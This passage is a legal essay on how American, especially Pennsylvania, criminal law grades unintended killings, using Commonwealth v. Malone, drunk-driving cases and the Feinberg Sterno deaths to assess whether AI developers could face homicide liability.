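# Commonwealth v. Malone and the criminal liability of AI developers whose systems kill

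## How criminal law grades a death that nobody intended

Criminal homicide is the unlawful killing of one human being by another. American states grade it mainly by the killer's state of mind, so the same death can be murder, a lesser crime or no crime. Deaths that nobody intended are the hardest to grade. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a well-known case on such deaths, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had shot a friend without meaning to kill him.

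Artificial intelligence raises the same problem. An AI system might contribute to the death of a third party, someone who neither used nor made it. The developer that built the system and the deployer that put it into use (often the same company) almost certainly did not want anyone to die. Whether either could still be guilty of homicide depends on rules that legislators and judges developed for people who caused deaths with cars and guns.

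### From accident to intent

A driver hits and kills a boy outside a school. In the mildest version of this case, she is under the speed limit and watching the road when he runs out from between two parked vans. That is an accident, and she has committed no crime. She has probably committed none even if she glanced at the radio for a second, though the boy's family might then win a lawsuit.

If the driver reads messages on her phone for half a minute at fifty miles an hour and never notices the school, she is criminally negligent. She perceives no danger, but any reasonable person would have, and her lapse is gross. If she instead sees the children by the kerb, realises that she could hit one and keeps her speed up because she is late, she is reckless.

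Suppose the driver is also drunk. She scrapes a parked car, narrowly misses a cyclist, and then accelerates to ninety towards a crowded pedestrian crossing, still hoping to hit no one. A jury could now find malice, the state of mind that makes a killing murder. She would intend to kill only if she steered at a pedestrian, but legal malice also includes extreme disregard for human life, and it doesn't require spite. Lawyers call malice implied when it is inferred from a deliberate act done in disregard of grave danger to life, and they call the resulting killing depraved-heart murder.

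### The definitions and the offences

The standard definitions come from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures. The Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the code in 1962. The code binds no court by itself, but by 1984 it had influenced, in some part, thirty-four new state codes, including Pennsylvania's, according to the Institute's director, Herbert Wechsler.

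Under section 2.02 of the Code, recklessness means that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", here the risk that someone will die. Negligence means that the person "should be aware" of such a risk but is not. Either way, the conduct must be a "gross deviation" from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done, so the glance at the radio is not enough. The risk must also be unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, quotes the Code's reporter, who uses the example of a surgeon to show that a person can take even a substantial risk for a proper purpose without being reckless. An AI company would presumably make a similar argument about a useful product.

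The Code's homicide offences use these definitions. A negligent killing is negligent homicide (section 210.4) and a reckless one is manslaughter (210.3). A reckless killing becomes murder (210.2) when the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", a phrase the drafters chose to replace the older language of malice. Reckless endangerment (211.2), a much lesser crime, covers reckless conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. For this offence, a court presumes both recklessness and danger if the defendant knowingly pointed a firearm at someone, even if he believed it was unloaded.

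Pennsylvania adopted the definitions of recklessness and negligence almost word for word but kept malice and the degrees of murder. Under the state's homicide statute, first-degree murder is an intentional killing, second-degree murder is a killing in the course of a listed felony such as robbery, and third-degree murder is "all other kinds of murder" (section 2502(c)). Killings with implied malice are now third-degree murder. Malone's conviction was for second-degree murder because the degrees had different meanings in 1946.

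Section 2504 defines involuntary manslaughter as causing a death as the "direct result" of reckless or grossly negligent conduct. Despite the words "grossly negligent", it probably does not cover the driver who never noticed the school, because the Pennsylvania Supreme Court treated gross negligence in this statute as equivalent to recklessness in *Commonwealth v. Huggins* (2003). Pennsylvania's offence of recklessly endangering another person (section 2705) matches the Code's endangerment offence but omits the presumption about firearms.

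| State of mind | Model Penal Code | Pennsylvania today | Maximum in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal negligence, death results | Negligent homicide, third-degree felony | No general offence | None |
| Recklessness, no injury needed | Reckless endangerment, misdemeanor | Reckless endangerment, second-degree misdemeanor | 2 years |
| Recklessness, death results | Manslaughter, second-degree felony | Involuntary manslaughter, first-degree misdemeanor | 5 years |
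| Implied malice or extreme indifference, death results | Murder, first-degree felony | Third-degree murder, first-degree felony | 40 years |
| Intent, death results | Murder, first-degree felony | First-degree murder | Life imprisonment or death |

FindLaw's *Sentence for murder, murder of unborn child* (2025) gives the murder terms, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Sentence of imprisonment for misdemeanors* gives the shorter ones. Involuntary manslaughter becomes a felony when the victim is a child under twelve in the defendant's care, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Sentence of imprisonment for felony* sets the maximum at ten years.

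An unintended killing can carry five years in prison or forty, depending on how great a risk the defendant knowingly ran. Pennsylvania's judges have disagreed about how great that risk must be for the heavier penalty. The state's Supreme Court settled the wording in May 2026, in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin R. Peters* (Dougherty, 2026). Peters had drunk for hours after an office party, turned down a lift, forced up the barrier of a parking garage and driven onto Interstate 95. He was reaching for his phone at about 115 miles an hour when he hit a slow car with its flashers on. Two people died in the fire. He argued that malice in a drunk-driving case required death or serious injury to be "essentially certain", a phrase from the court's own earlier opinions, and four of the nine judges on the court below had agreed with him. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that malice,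 whatever the conduct, means consciously disregarding an "unjustified and extremely high risk" that one's actions might cause death or serious injury. Peters's sentence of 19½ to 39 years stood.

Most drunk drivers who kill still fall short of malice. Dougherty recounts the case of Comer, whose car rubbed the kerb an instant before the fatal crash. The court found too little evidence of malice. Kling, by contrast, had warnings and time to act on them. He raced down a winding mountain road past five warning signs, nearly hit an oncoming motorist and carried on until he struck another car. His conviction, which required malice, was upheld. Four of the judges who voted against Peters in the lower court added that a warning is evidence of malice but not required for it, which seems right because a person can understand a danger without being warned.

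### Foreseeable is weaker than consciously disregarded

Recklessness and implied malice depend on whether the defendant was aware of the risk, while a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated it. The common argument that a company should answer for a death because it was foreseeable therefore does not, by itself, establish either mental state. New York's legislature made this explicit in its definition of recklessness. Under the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states*, a reckless person is one who is "aware of and consciously disregards" the risk.

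In the school example, a photograph of the warning sign is enough to show that the danger was foreseeable. To show recklessness, the prosecutor has to persuade a jury that the driver saw the sign or the children and understood the danger. Defendants seldom admit that, so prosecutors rely on inference. An obvious danger is some evidence that the defendant noticed it, and an earlier near miss is better evidence. In *Packer*, another Pennsylvania case cited in Dougherty's opinion, a driver inhaled aerosol fumes, passed out and killed someone. She had read the warning label and had passed out from the fumes before.

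Judges sometimes blur the distinction between foreseeability and awareness. One formula in *Packer* finds malice where the defendant "could reasonably anticipate" death or serious injury as the likely consequence, which on its own describes foreseeability. But the formula also requires that the defendant ignored that consequence, which means he must have been aware of it.

Questions about AI developers' liability often depend on this gap because much about their systems is hard to predict. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes two kinds of unpredictability. A generative model may answer the same input differently each time, and it may show abilities its makers did not expect. The guide concludes that this unpredictability arguably shields developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge or wilfulness, but that they could still be liable for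 recklessness if decision-makers knew of a specific danger and did nothing.

However, a developer's inability to predict a particular output does little to rule out recklessness if its staff knew that outputs of that kind were likely and could kill. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, but not the ability to predict the specific event. Peters could not have predicted which car he would hit, or whether he would hit one at all that night, and this did not help him. The evidence against a developer would be test results, incident reports, complaints and internal warnings, together with what managers did after reading them.

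A company that tests its system carefully and documents a lethal flaw can therefore be worse off than one that never looked. The first has created proof of its own awareness, while the second may be merely negligent, and negligence does not support a general homicide charge in Pennsylvania. But careful testing followed by real precautions is good evidence against a gross deviation from proper conduct. And an executive who avoids a test because he suspects what it would show is already aware of a risk, which is all the knowledge that recklessness requires.

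### Act, cause and other people's choices

Besides a culpable state of mind, the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code requires a voluntary act, such as driving, or a failure to act where the law imposed a duty. A bystander who watches a stranger's child walk into the road has usually committed no crime by standing still, but the child's parent may have, because parents have a legal duty to protect their children. Releasing an AI system is plainly an act. Failing to withdraw it, or to report a dangerous user to the police, looks more like an omission if it stands alone, and a prosecutor who relied on it would have to identify a legal duty to act.

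The act must also cause the death, in two senses. Causation in fact means that the victim would not have died without the act. Even remote events, such as the driver's birth, meet this test. Proximate cause limits liability to acts close enough to the death for the law to hold the person who committed them responsible. Section 2.03 of the Code replaces that phrase with a comparison between the actual result and the risk that made the conduct reckless. The death must fall within that risk, or at least be the same kind of harm and not "too remote or accidental" to bear on guilt. It does not matter if the person who died was not the one at risk. If the speeding driver misses everyone, but the noise of her engine startles a man three streets away and he falls off a ladder and dies, her speeding caused his death in fact, but the death hardly falls within the risk that made her speeding reckless.

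The Pennsylvania General Assembly adopted the same test in section 303. The test is hardest to apply when another act, often someone else's crime, comes between the defendant's conduct and the death, as in *People v. Crumbley*, the Michigan prosecution of a school shooter's parents.

When a user commits the killing, prosecutors might instead argue that the company aided him. That theory has a stricter mental requirement because, as Just Security explains, aiding a crime generally requires a purpose to see it succeed, and knowledge plus indifference is not enough. Federal prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. A charge of reckless homicide does not require proof of such a purpose, because it accuses the company of its own recklessness, but it makes causation harder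 to argue.

Under section 210.5 of the Code, causing a suicide is criminal homicide only if the defendant did so purposely, by force, duress or deception, so recklessness is not enough. Pennsylvania's section 2505 is nearly identical. A chatbot user's suicide therefore raises a different legal question from the death of a third party.

### When a company's employees know

A company has no mind with which to disregard a risk, so courts need rules of corporate attribution to decide when employees' acts and knowledge count as the company's. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (1991) dates the end of corporate immunity from criminal law to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of a railroad and its manager for paying illegal rebates to shippers. Federal courts built on that decision a broad rule under which a company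 is criminally liable for the crime of any employee, however junior, who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

The Model Penal Code has a narrower rule for homicide, which Pennsylvania copied in section 307. A corporation is liable only if its board of directors or a "high managerial agent" authorised, requested, commanded, performed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with enough responsibility that his conduct may fairly represent company policy.

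If a junior engineer discovers that a system gives some users dangerous instructions and releases an update anyway, the broad rule lets the prosecutor build the case on her conduct. The Code's rule requires him to connect the offence to somebody senior, which he probably cannot do if she told nobody. He could make that connection if she had emailed the executive in charge of the launch, who read the email and went ahead. Large companies divide knowledge among many people, so the narrower rule may protect the firms where the most is at stake. Legislators can choose the broad rule instead. For offences outside the criminal code, both the Code and Pennsylvania apply it where the legislature plainly meant to reach corporations, usually with a defence for companies whose responsible manager took due care.

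Convicting the company does not excuse the people in it. An executive who commits a crime on the company's behalf is as guilty as if he had acted for himself, and he can go to prison. The company cannot be imprisoned, but under the Code it can be fined up to $10,000 for manslaughter or double what it gained from the offence, whichever is larger. For a large company, only the second figure would matter.

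### Criminal and civil recklessness

The same death can lead to a prosecution and a lawsuit. In the prosecution, the state seeks punishment and must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. In the lawsuit, the victim's family or estate seeks money and ordinarily has to show only that its account is more likely true than not. Most of that money is compensation, which often requires only ordinary negligence. Punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant, usually require recklessness or worse.

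But "reckless" can mean different things in civil and criminal court. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the US Supreme Court observed that civil law generally calls a person reckless if he ignores a high risk that he knew about or that was so obvious he should have known, while criminal law generally requires that he actually knew. States vary in how far they follow the civil definition. Where they do, a civil jury could find that the driver who never looked up from her phone was reckless, while a criminal jury that also believed she never noticed the danger would have to acquit her of manslaughter. A civil jury could likewise find an AI company reckless without finding that anyone there saw the danger.

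## Commonwealth v. Malone: the shooting, the ruling and its limits

James Malone knew his revolver was loaded when he shot and killed his friend, because he had loaded it himself. On appeal, his lawyer argued that he was guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that he had committed murder even though he had not meant to kill his friend.

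### The shooting

Malone, who was seventeen, and William Long, who was thirteen, were friends. Malone and his mother were staying with Long's family in Lancaster while Malone's father and brother were in the armed forces. In February 1945 Malone picked up a .32-calibre revolver at his uncle's home. On the afternoon before the shooting, Long took a cartridge from his father's room and the two boys put it in the gun.

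On the evening of 26 February Malone went to the cinema with the revolver in his raincoat pocket and afterwards met Long in a dairy store. They sat at the back for ten minutes, where Malone took out the gun and loaded the chamber to the right of the firing pin. Then they moved to the lunch counter and ate. Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker". Long answered, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone put the muzzle against Long's right side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull. "Did I hit you, Billy? Gee, Kid, I'm sorry," Malone said. Long died two days later.

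Russian poker is better known as Russian roulette. Chief Justice Maxey, who wrote the court's opinion, explained that each player in turn puts one cartridge in one of a revolver's five chambers, spins the cylinder, holds the muzzle to his temple and pulls the trigger. Malone departed from the usual game by risking Long's life instead of his own.

Malone testified that he did not intend to harm Long or "expect to have the gun go off". The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to five to ten years in prison. Long had supplied the cartridge and agreed to the game, but Maxey treated neither fact as an excuse.

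### Malice without intent to kill

First-degree murder required a specific intent to kill, which the jury had not found. Maxey described second-degree murder as having every element of first-degree murder except that intent, so the appeal depended on whether Malone had acted with malice. Maxey concluded that gross recklessness amounts to malice if the person acting "must reasonably anticipate" that someone else's death is "likely to result".

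The idea goes back at least to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who gave "coolly discharging a gun among a multitude of people" as an example of murder. Such a shooter may not care whom he hits, or whether he hits anyone. Malone's act is hard to distinguish from that example, except that Malone had a single target and could hardly miss.

Maxey's Pennsylvania authorities were less solid than his confident tone suggests. He took his description of malice from *Commonwealth v. Drum* (1868), in which Agnew told the jury that malice includes "wickedness of disposition, hardness of heart, cruelty, recklessness of consequences", even where the killer meant no harm to any particular person. But Drum had stabbed a man in the side during a street quarrel, and his jury mostly had to choose between premeditated murder, a killing in hot blood and self-defence.

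In *Commonwealth v. Hillman* (1899), McCollum dealt with an even more deliberate killing. Hillman had bought a revolver a few days before he murdered a girl under fifteen, and his only defence was insanity. Maxey quoted the trial judge's instructions, which included the statement "Reckless conduct that results in the death of another is malice." Taken literally, this statement would turn every reckless manslaughter into murder. The Supreme Court had approved the instructions as a whole, but recklessness was not in dispute.

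In the third case, *Commonwealth v. Mayberry*, a driver had taken a bend too fast in New Castle and hit a car with a child in it. The court threw out his conviction for voluntary manslaughter because the evidence showed only involuntary manslaughter. Maxey wrote that the court had "declared" that a driver who wantonly hurls his car into a crowd "ought to face the same consequences" as a man who kills by wantonly firing a gun. But Schaffer (1927) was discussing a hypothetical driver, and wrote only that the court was "not prepared to say that he ought not to".

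Maxey found the language he needed in these three cases, but the court had not upheld a murder conviction for a merely reckless killing in any of them. Blackstone's example supports his ruling better than the Pennsylvania precedents do.

### An accidental death from a deliberate act

The trial judge had told the jurors that they could not convict Malone of any offence if Long's death was accidental. Maxey thought this instruction was a serious mistake, though it had helped Malone. A death can be accidental in that nobody wanted it, and still result from something the killer did on purpose.

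He illustrated this with the stools at the lunch counter. If Malone had clumsily knocked Long off his stool and the fall had killed him, both the act and the death would have been accidental. But Malone had deliberately pressed a gun he knew to be loaded against Long's body and pulled the trigger three times, so only the death was accidental. By the same reasoning, a man who beats someone savagely, intending terrible injuries but not death, can also be guilty of second-degree murder if the victim dies.

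Maxey also criticised an instruction that had hurt Malone, in which the trial judge said that the law presumes every unlawful killing to be malicious. That was too broad, because involuntary manslaughter is an unlawful killing without malice. Maxey insisted that an "inadvertent or negligent act" cannot be murder. But he concluded that the rest of the instructions had protected Malone well enough.

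Maxey rejected Malone's remaining argument, that the crime was only involuntary manslaughter. He wrote that Malone had acted intentionally and in "reckless and wanton disregard of the consequences", and that the killing "was, therefore, murder". It did not matter that he had no motive.

The court therefore held that Malone's recklessness was bad enough to count as malice. *Malone* is easy to misread as a ruling that recklessness is enough for manslaughter, because under modern definitions ordinary recklessness does support a conviction for involuntary manslaughter. That reading is closer to the defence's position, which the court rejected.

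Nor did prosecutors charge Malone with reckless endangerment, which is a crime even if nobody is hurt. Pennsylvania had no such offence in 1946. The state introduced it in its Crimes Code, which was enacted in December 1972 and took effect in June 1973, according to the statutory history on the legal database Casemine.

### Where sixty per cent comes from

Maxey wrote that the consequences of Malone's act were "at least sixty per cent certain". He did not explain the figure, but it almost certainly comes from dividing three trigger pulls by five chambers. Each pull turns the cylinder by one place, so three pulls try three different chambers. If the cartridge is equally likely to be in any of the five, the chance that it is in one of those three is 3/5.

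This assumes that Malone did not spin the cylinder between pulls. Maxey mentioned a twirl when he described the game, but not when he described what Malone did. If Malone had spun it before every pull, the chance of no shot in three pulls would have been (4/5)³, or about 51 per cent, and the chance of a shot about 49 per cent.

| Pull | Risk on this pull, no spinning | Total risk so far | Risk on this pull, spun each time | Total risk so far |
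|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/5 | 20% | 1/5 | 20% |
| Second | 1/4 | 40% | 1/5 | 36% |
| Third | 1/3 | 60% | 1/5 | 49% |

If the cylinder isn't spun between pulls, each harmless click makes the next pull more dangerous, because it rules out an empty chamber. By the third pull the risk was one in three. Maxey reached sixty per cent by treating the three pulls as a single course of conduct, a choice that matters a great deal when adding up small risks.

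Another weakness of the figure is that it gives only the chance that the gun would fire. Some people survive a bullet in the side, so the chance that Long would die was lower, and "at least sixty per cent" was too high if "consequences" meant death.

Nothing in Maxey's reasoning makes sixty per cent a minimum for murder. His rule was that death must be "likely", and he used the number to show how plainly Malone's act satisfied it. He did not say how he would have ruled if the gun had fired on the first pull, when the risk was one in five. A man who fires a single shot towards a scattered crowd may well run a smaller risk than one in five, and Blackstone's example gives no probability.

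Later judges have not used the sixty per cent figure as a threshold either. Donohue (2017) quoted the passage in *Commonwealth v. Packer* but did not try to calculate the danger in the case before her. In 2026 Dougherty wrote that a defendant's conduct must make death or serious injury "very likely", and gave no percentage. The figure is best read as a description of what Malone did.

A defendant could still use it. One chance in five is not "very likely" in ordinary English, and one in a thousand certainly isn't. Donohue also quoted *Commonwealth v. Ludwig* (2005), in which the court said malice is significantly more than disregarding "a chance or possibility of death". A defendant who took a real but remote risk would have good reason to cite *Malone* as a contrast.

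### What Malone had to realise

The phrase "must reasonably anticipate" is ambiguous. It could mean that any reasonable person holding that gun would have expected a death, whatever Malone himself was thinking, or it could mean that Malone must have realised the danger. The first reading is a test of foreseeability, under which someone who was only careless could be guilty of murder.

Malone testified that he had put the cartridge in the first chamber to the right of the one in line to fire. In a five-shot revolver, a cartridge in that position fires on the first pull if the cylinder turns one way and on the fourth if it turns the other. Malone may have believed he had three safe pulls, which would explain why he did not expect a shot, but not why the gun fired on the third pull. Maxey did not address this.

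The evidence would matter more today, because Pennsylvania's test is now whether the defendant consciously disregarded an extremely high risk. Dougherty traces that wording to *Commonwealth v. Taylor* (1975), in which a drunk driver hit two boys on bicycles and killed one. It comes from a concurring opinion that four justices supported, enough for a majority. If a jury believed that Malone had counted the chambers and thought the gun could not fire, it should acquit him of murder under this test, because he would not have knowingly run an extremely high risk. He would still have been stupid, and perhaps guilty of a lesser crime.

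I doubt that many juries would believe it.

Malone had proposed Russian poker, which is pointless unless the gun might go off. Dougherty similarly observed in 2026 that a court would infer malice from pointing a loaded gun at someone's head, whether or not a bystander had warned that it was unsafe. Malone would probably be convicted again, but the prosecutor would have to persuade the jury of what he had understood.

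### The rule after 1946

For decades Pennsylvania judges used both readings. Jones (1970) chose the looser one in *Commonwealth v. Lovely*. Lovely had argued with a man inside a house, fetched a loaded shotgun from his car, pointed it at the front door and called for the man to come out. A bystander tried to take the gun away, and it fired in the struggle, killing a woman at the door. Jones quoted *Malone* and upheld the conviction for second-degree murder because Lovely "should have reasonably anticipated" that someone would try to stop him and that the gun "might go off".

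This stretched *Malone* far. Malone pulled the trigger on purpose, while Lovely's gun fired during a scuffle that another man had started. "Might go off" is also a much weaker standard than "likely to result". Jones discussed neither difference in his opinion, which is a few paragraphs long.

In 1974 the Pennsylvania General Assembly rearranged the degrees of murder, and killings like Malone's went from second-degree to third-degree murder. Second-degree murder now covers only killings during felonies. It carried an automatic sentence of life without parole until the state's Supreme Court ended that rule in March 2026 (Scolforo and Levy, 2026, *Pennsylvania court upends mandatory use of life-without-parole for second-degree murder*).

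The looser reading persisted after the name changed. In *Commonwealth v. Young* (1981), a man pointed a gun at his victim and shot him. According to the summary in *Commonwealth v. Scales* (1994), he claimed he had only wanted to scare the victim and did not know the gun was loaded. The Supreme Court found malice anyway. It described his conduct as a conscious disregard of an extremely high risk, but also wrote that he "should have known" it was likely to cause serious injury or death. These are different findings, consistent only if Young suspected the gun might be loaded, which is plausible for a man who hadn't checked.

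Danielle Packer's case is a much better example of awareness. She and her fiancé bought cans of aerosol dust remover and inhaled the gas in a car park. He estimated she had done this ten to thirty times before, and she knew it made her black out. Before driving off she asked him, "How much do you trust me?" He replied, "Am I going to die tonight?" She inhaled more at a red light, lost consciousness and drove head-on into Matthew Snyder's car five minutes after leaving the car park, killing him.

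Donohue upheld Packer's conviction for third-degree murder and compared Packer's decision to drive with playing Russian roulette. In both, she wrote, the defendant is "virtually guaranteeing some manner of accident". That exaggerates the risk of Russian roulette, since the first pull is harmless four times out of five. But Donohue was careful about what Packer knew, relying on the warning label, the earlier blackouts and the question to the fiancé. She also stressed that most drunk drivers who kill are guilty of ordinary recklessness and should not face a murder charge.

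The danger was less obvious in the case of Kenneth Frye, a bouncer in Philadelphia. In 2022 he walked up to Eric Pope, a drunk customer who had been dancing in the street, and punched him once in the face. Pope fell, hit his head and died. The trial judge dismissed the murder charge, ruling that one punch without a weapon cannot show malice. Writing for the Superior Court, the state's intermediate appeal court, Sullivan (2024) reversed that decision in *Commonwealth v. Frye*. She held that there was no such rule and that a jury could find malice because Frye was much larger, Pope had not provoked him, and Frye knew that Pope was drunk and defenceless.

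Sullivan distinguished two earlier deaths. In one, a man punched a drinking companion of about his own size. In the other, a neighbour quarrelling about a dog pushed a bigger man, who fell backwards over a porch railing and landed on his neck. The court had called that death the "tragic but improbable result of a single push".

Sullivan decided only that the prosecution had enough evidence to go to trial. PhillyVoice's *Former Tabu Lounge bouncer convicted of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the jury acquitted Frye of third-degree murder and convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. Malone's jurors may not have had that option. Under the rule that Schaffer applied in *Mayberry*, a jury could not return a verdict of involuntary manslaughter on a murder indictment, which Mayberry's jury had tried to do. If the rule still held in 1945, some of Malone's jurors may have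 chosen murder because the alternative was to acquit him.

### A driver who was not a murderer

Eighteen years before *Malone*, the same court reversed a driver's murder conviction. The driver, aged twenty, was going downhill at twenty to twenty-five miles an hour in Wilkes-Barre Township when he hit a couple walking in the road with a baby carriage. The husband and the baby died. Witnesses disagreed about whether the driver was drunk and whether his lights were on.

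In *Commonwealth v. McLaughlin* (1928), the judges disagreed about what the driver's behaviour after the collision proved. The car travelled about 200 feet past the collision, and the driver then ran back and helped get the injured to hospital. Schaffer, for the majority, thought this was inconsistent with "wickedness of disposition or hardness of heart". Simpson, dissenting, suggested that the driver might have decided he would be better off returning than fleeing, and said that the jury was best placed to judge. The majority left prosecutors free to try the driver for involuntary manslaughter.

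What each man did beforehand explains the different outcomes better than remorse, since Malone lost even though he apologised the moment the gun went off. Schaffer found no proof that McLaughlin had driven with wanton disregard for anyone's safety, and the lower court had emphasised that he failed to see the family in time. Malone, however, knew exactly where Long was and had the gun against his side.

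### Six features for testing later cases

Malone's case was easy in several respects, and few later defendants resemble him in all of them. Six features are useful for comparison. The first four correspond to parts of the legal test for malice. The last two are facts that nobody disputed in 1946 but that companies often contest when they are prosecuted.

1. A deliberate act. Malone meant to pull the trigger, even though he did not mean to kill. In *Lovely* the deliberate act was pointing the gun, and the shot came later.

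2. Known danger. Malone had loaded the gun and proposed a game that depended on its being dangerous. Packer had blacked out before. With a less familiar danger, a prosecutor needs evidence of what the defendant had seen or been told.

3. High probability. On Maxey's figures the gun was more likely to fire than not. No Pennsylvania court has fixed a minimum, but a remote possibility of death is not enough.

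4. No social value. Maxey called Malone's act "uncalled-for", and the modern test requires an "unjustified" risk. The relevant question is whether there was a good reason to take that particular risk. Driving is useful, but that did not help Packer, who had no good reason to inhale gas at a red light.

5. A direct causal path. Malone held the gun against Long's body, and nobody else had to do anything for Long to die. If another person's choice comes between the defendant's act and the death, the defendant can argue that the other person caused it.

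6. One person who both knew and acted. Malone loaded the gun, understood what it was and fired it. In a company that builds an AI system, one employee may discover a danger, a second may decide to release the system, and a third may never have heard of the problem while running it.

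## Sellers and owners of dangerous things: Feinberg, Penn Valley Resorts and Knoller

A company that builds an AI system for other people to use is more like a supplier or owner of something dangerous than like Malone, who held the gun against the boy he killed. Suppliers and owners have faced homicide charges even when they never aimed the dangerous thing at anyone. Max Feinberg sold poisonous fuel to people who drank it. Penn Valley Resorts was charged after its president served whiskey to a drunk student and then handed him his car keys. Marjorie Knoller kept two dogs that killed her neighbour.

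### The Sterno deaths

Feinberg owned a cigar shop in the skid-row district of Philadelphia. He sold Sterno, a jellied alcohol made for cooking and heating, and some of his customers mixed it with water or cola and drank it. The ordinary product contained about 4 per cent methanol, the more poisonous of its two alcohols. No deaths from drinking it were known before December 1963, according to the Superior Court of Pennsylvania in *Commonwealth v. Feinberg* (1967).

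That month an industrial version with 54 per cent methanol reached the city. The cans looked the same as the old industrial ones except for the lids, which were marked with a skull and crossbones and the words "Danger. Poison." Feinberg, who bought industrial Sterno because it was cheaper, received ten cases on 21 December. He sold about 390 of the 720 cans and returned the rest a week later. Between 23 and 30 December, thirty-one people in the area died of methanol poisoning.

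Judge Guerin, sitting without a jury, convicted Feinberg on seventeen counts of involuntary manslaughter. Feinberg appealed five of them. The Superior Court reversed one because nobody could show that the dead man, Edward Harrell, had drunk any of the new Sterno. In *Commonwealth v. Feinberg* (1969), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the other four.

Guerin had relied heavily on the state's Pharmacy Act, which required sellers of poison to label it and question the buyer. Both appeal courts held that the Act covered only pharmacies, and the legislature did not ban the sale of such fuel until 1966. The convictions therefore had to rest on the reckless way Feinberg made sales that the Act did not forbid. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a reckless release merely by pointing out that no statute prohibited it.

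Feinberg plainly knew what his customers were doing. They ordered by saying "make one" or holding up fingers. He called the product shoe polish and asked them to hide it under their coats. The evidence that he knew the new cans were deadlier was thinner. The Superior Court accepted that he was unaware of the 54 per cent, but inferred that he had seen the warning, because he must have handled many of the cans himself. After the first deaths he told the boy who helped in the shop to tell the police there was no Sterno there. That instruction looks guilty, but it is weak evidence of what he knew when he made the earlier sales.

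The Supreme Court wrote that Feinberg "was aware, or should have been aware" that the Sterno was toxic. "Should have been aware" describes negligence, and since *Huggins* a Pennsylvania court should not uphold an involuntary manslaughter conviction on negligence alone. The Superior Court's finding that Feinberg knew of the warning and ignored it would still be enough.

If all thirty-one deaths came from Feinberg's stock, about one person died for every thirteen cans he sold. No single sale was likely to kill anyone, but at least one death was close to certain over the whole week. Prosecutors charged him with involuntary manslaughter, so the courts never had to decide whether his conduct amounted to malice.

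### The customers' own choice

Feinberg argued that the drinkers had caused their own deaths. He cited *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), in which the court had cleared a drag racer whose rival pulled out to pass him and hit a truck. Justice Jones rejected this argument. He quoted *Thiede v. State*, a 1921 Nebraska case about poisoned moonshine, in which the court held that the drinking did not break the chain of causation because it was what the supplier had "contemplated", and that the drinker's own carelessness was no defence to a criminal charge.

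Justice Roberts, concurring, wrote more precisely that the customers' acts posed no difficulty because they were "exactly what appellant knew would take place", which is a narrower standard than foreseeability.

Three of the four victims drank Sterno that someone else had bought. Juanita Williams's common-law husband brought home the cans that killed her, and he later went blind. So Feinberg was held responsible for the deaths of people he may not have sold to that week. But each victim chose to drink, while a bystander whom an AI user decides to kill makes no such choice.

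### Known misuse of an AI system

An AI developer is in a position like Feinberg's when its staff know that a user is misusing the system. Suppose employees read a user's conversations and realize that he is planning to poison people, but they leave his account open and the system keeps answering his questions. They know the customer, what he intends and how dangerous the help is. Warnings about particular ChatGPT users, which are at issue in lawsuits against OpenAI, matter because they can give staff this kind of knowledge.

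*Feinberg* gives much less support to the claim that developers must find out what their users are doing. Jones said the decision did not impose "a duty on all sellers of Sterno" to investigate their customers. It applied to a seller who knew that the buyer was an alcoholic and would drink the product. Roberts thought it crucial that Feinberg already knew, so whether he should have investigated was irrelevant.

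The comparison is also weak for a general-purpose model, because most of its users are harmless. A supermarket that sells Sterno to campers can be sure that someone will drink it, but this gives it no reason to suspect any particular customer. Just Security draws a similar distinction when discussing when a company aids its customers' crimes. FedEx offered suspect pharmacies the same delivery service as everyone else, while staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of Backpage's officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more.

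The Backpage charges required an intention to promote crime, and reckless homicide does not require one. But help designed for people who misuse a product is also good evidence of awareness, and Feinberg's talk of shoe polish is an example of such help.

A developer could also argue that withdrawing its model would deprive millions of people of something useful. This is a serious response to the accusation that the developer should never have released the model, but it does little to justify continuing to serve a user whom its staff had identified as dangerous, because closing his account would not deprive anyone else of the model.

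Proving causation in fact could be harder against an AI developer than it was against Feinberg. He was the city's only retail source of the new Sterno, and a toxicologist testified that in several cases only the new kind could have caused the death. A killer who learned a method from a chatbot might otherwise have found it in a library. Conversation records would show what the system told him, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the victim would have lived without that information.

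### A resort and its president

In May 1981, sixty students from a New York college drove to a resort in Potter County, Pennsylvania, for a dinner dance with an open bar. Their representatives had told the resort's president, Edwin Clancy, that most of the students were under twenty-one, the legal drinking age. By one in the morning William Frazer, a twenty-year-old student, was visibly drunk and complained that his double whiskey was too small. Clancy topped it up, let him order another and remarked that Frazer had a drinking problem.

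Frazer's friends tried to stop him from driving. Clancy prevented one of them from calling the police, and later pushed another, Phillip Knapp, out of the building when Knapp tried to call. Clancy then took Frazer's car keys from Knapp, gave them to Frazer and went home. Frazer crashed about six and a half miles away and died.

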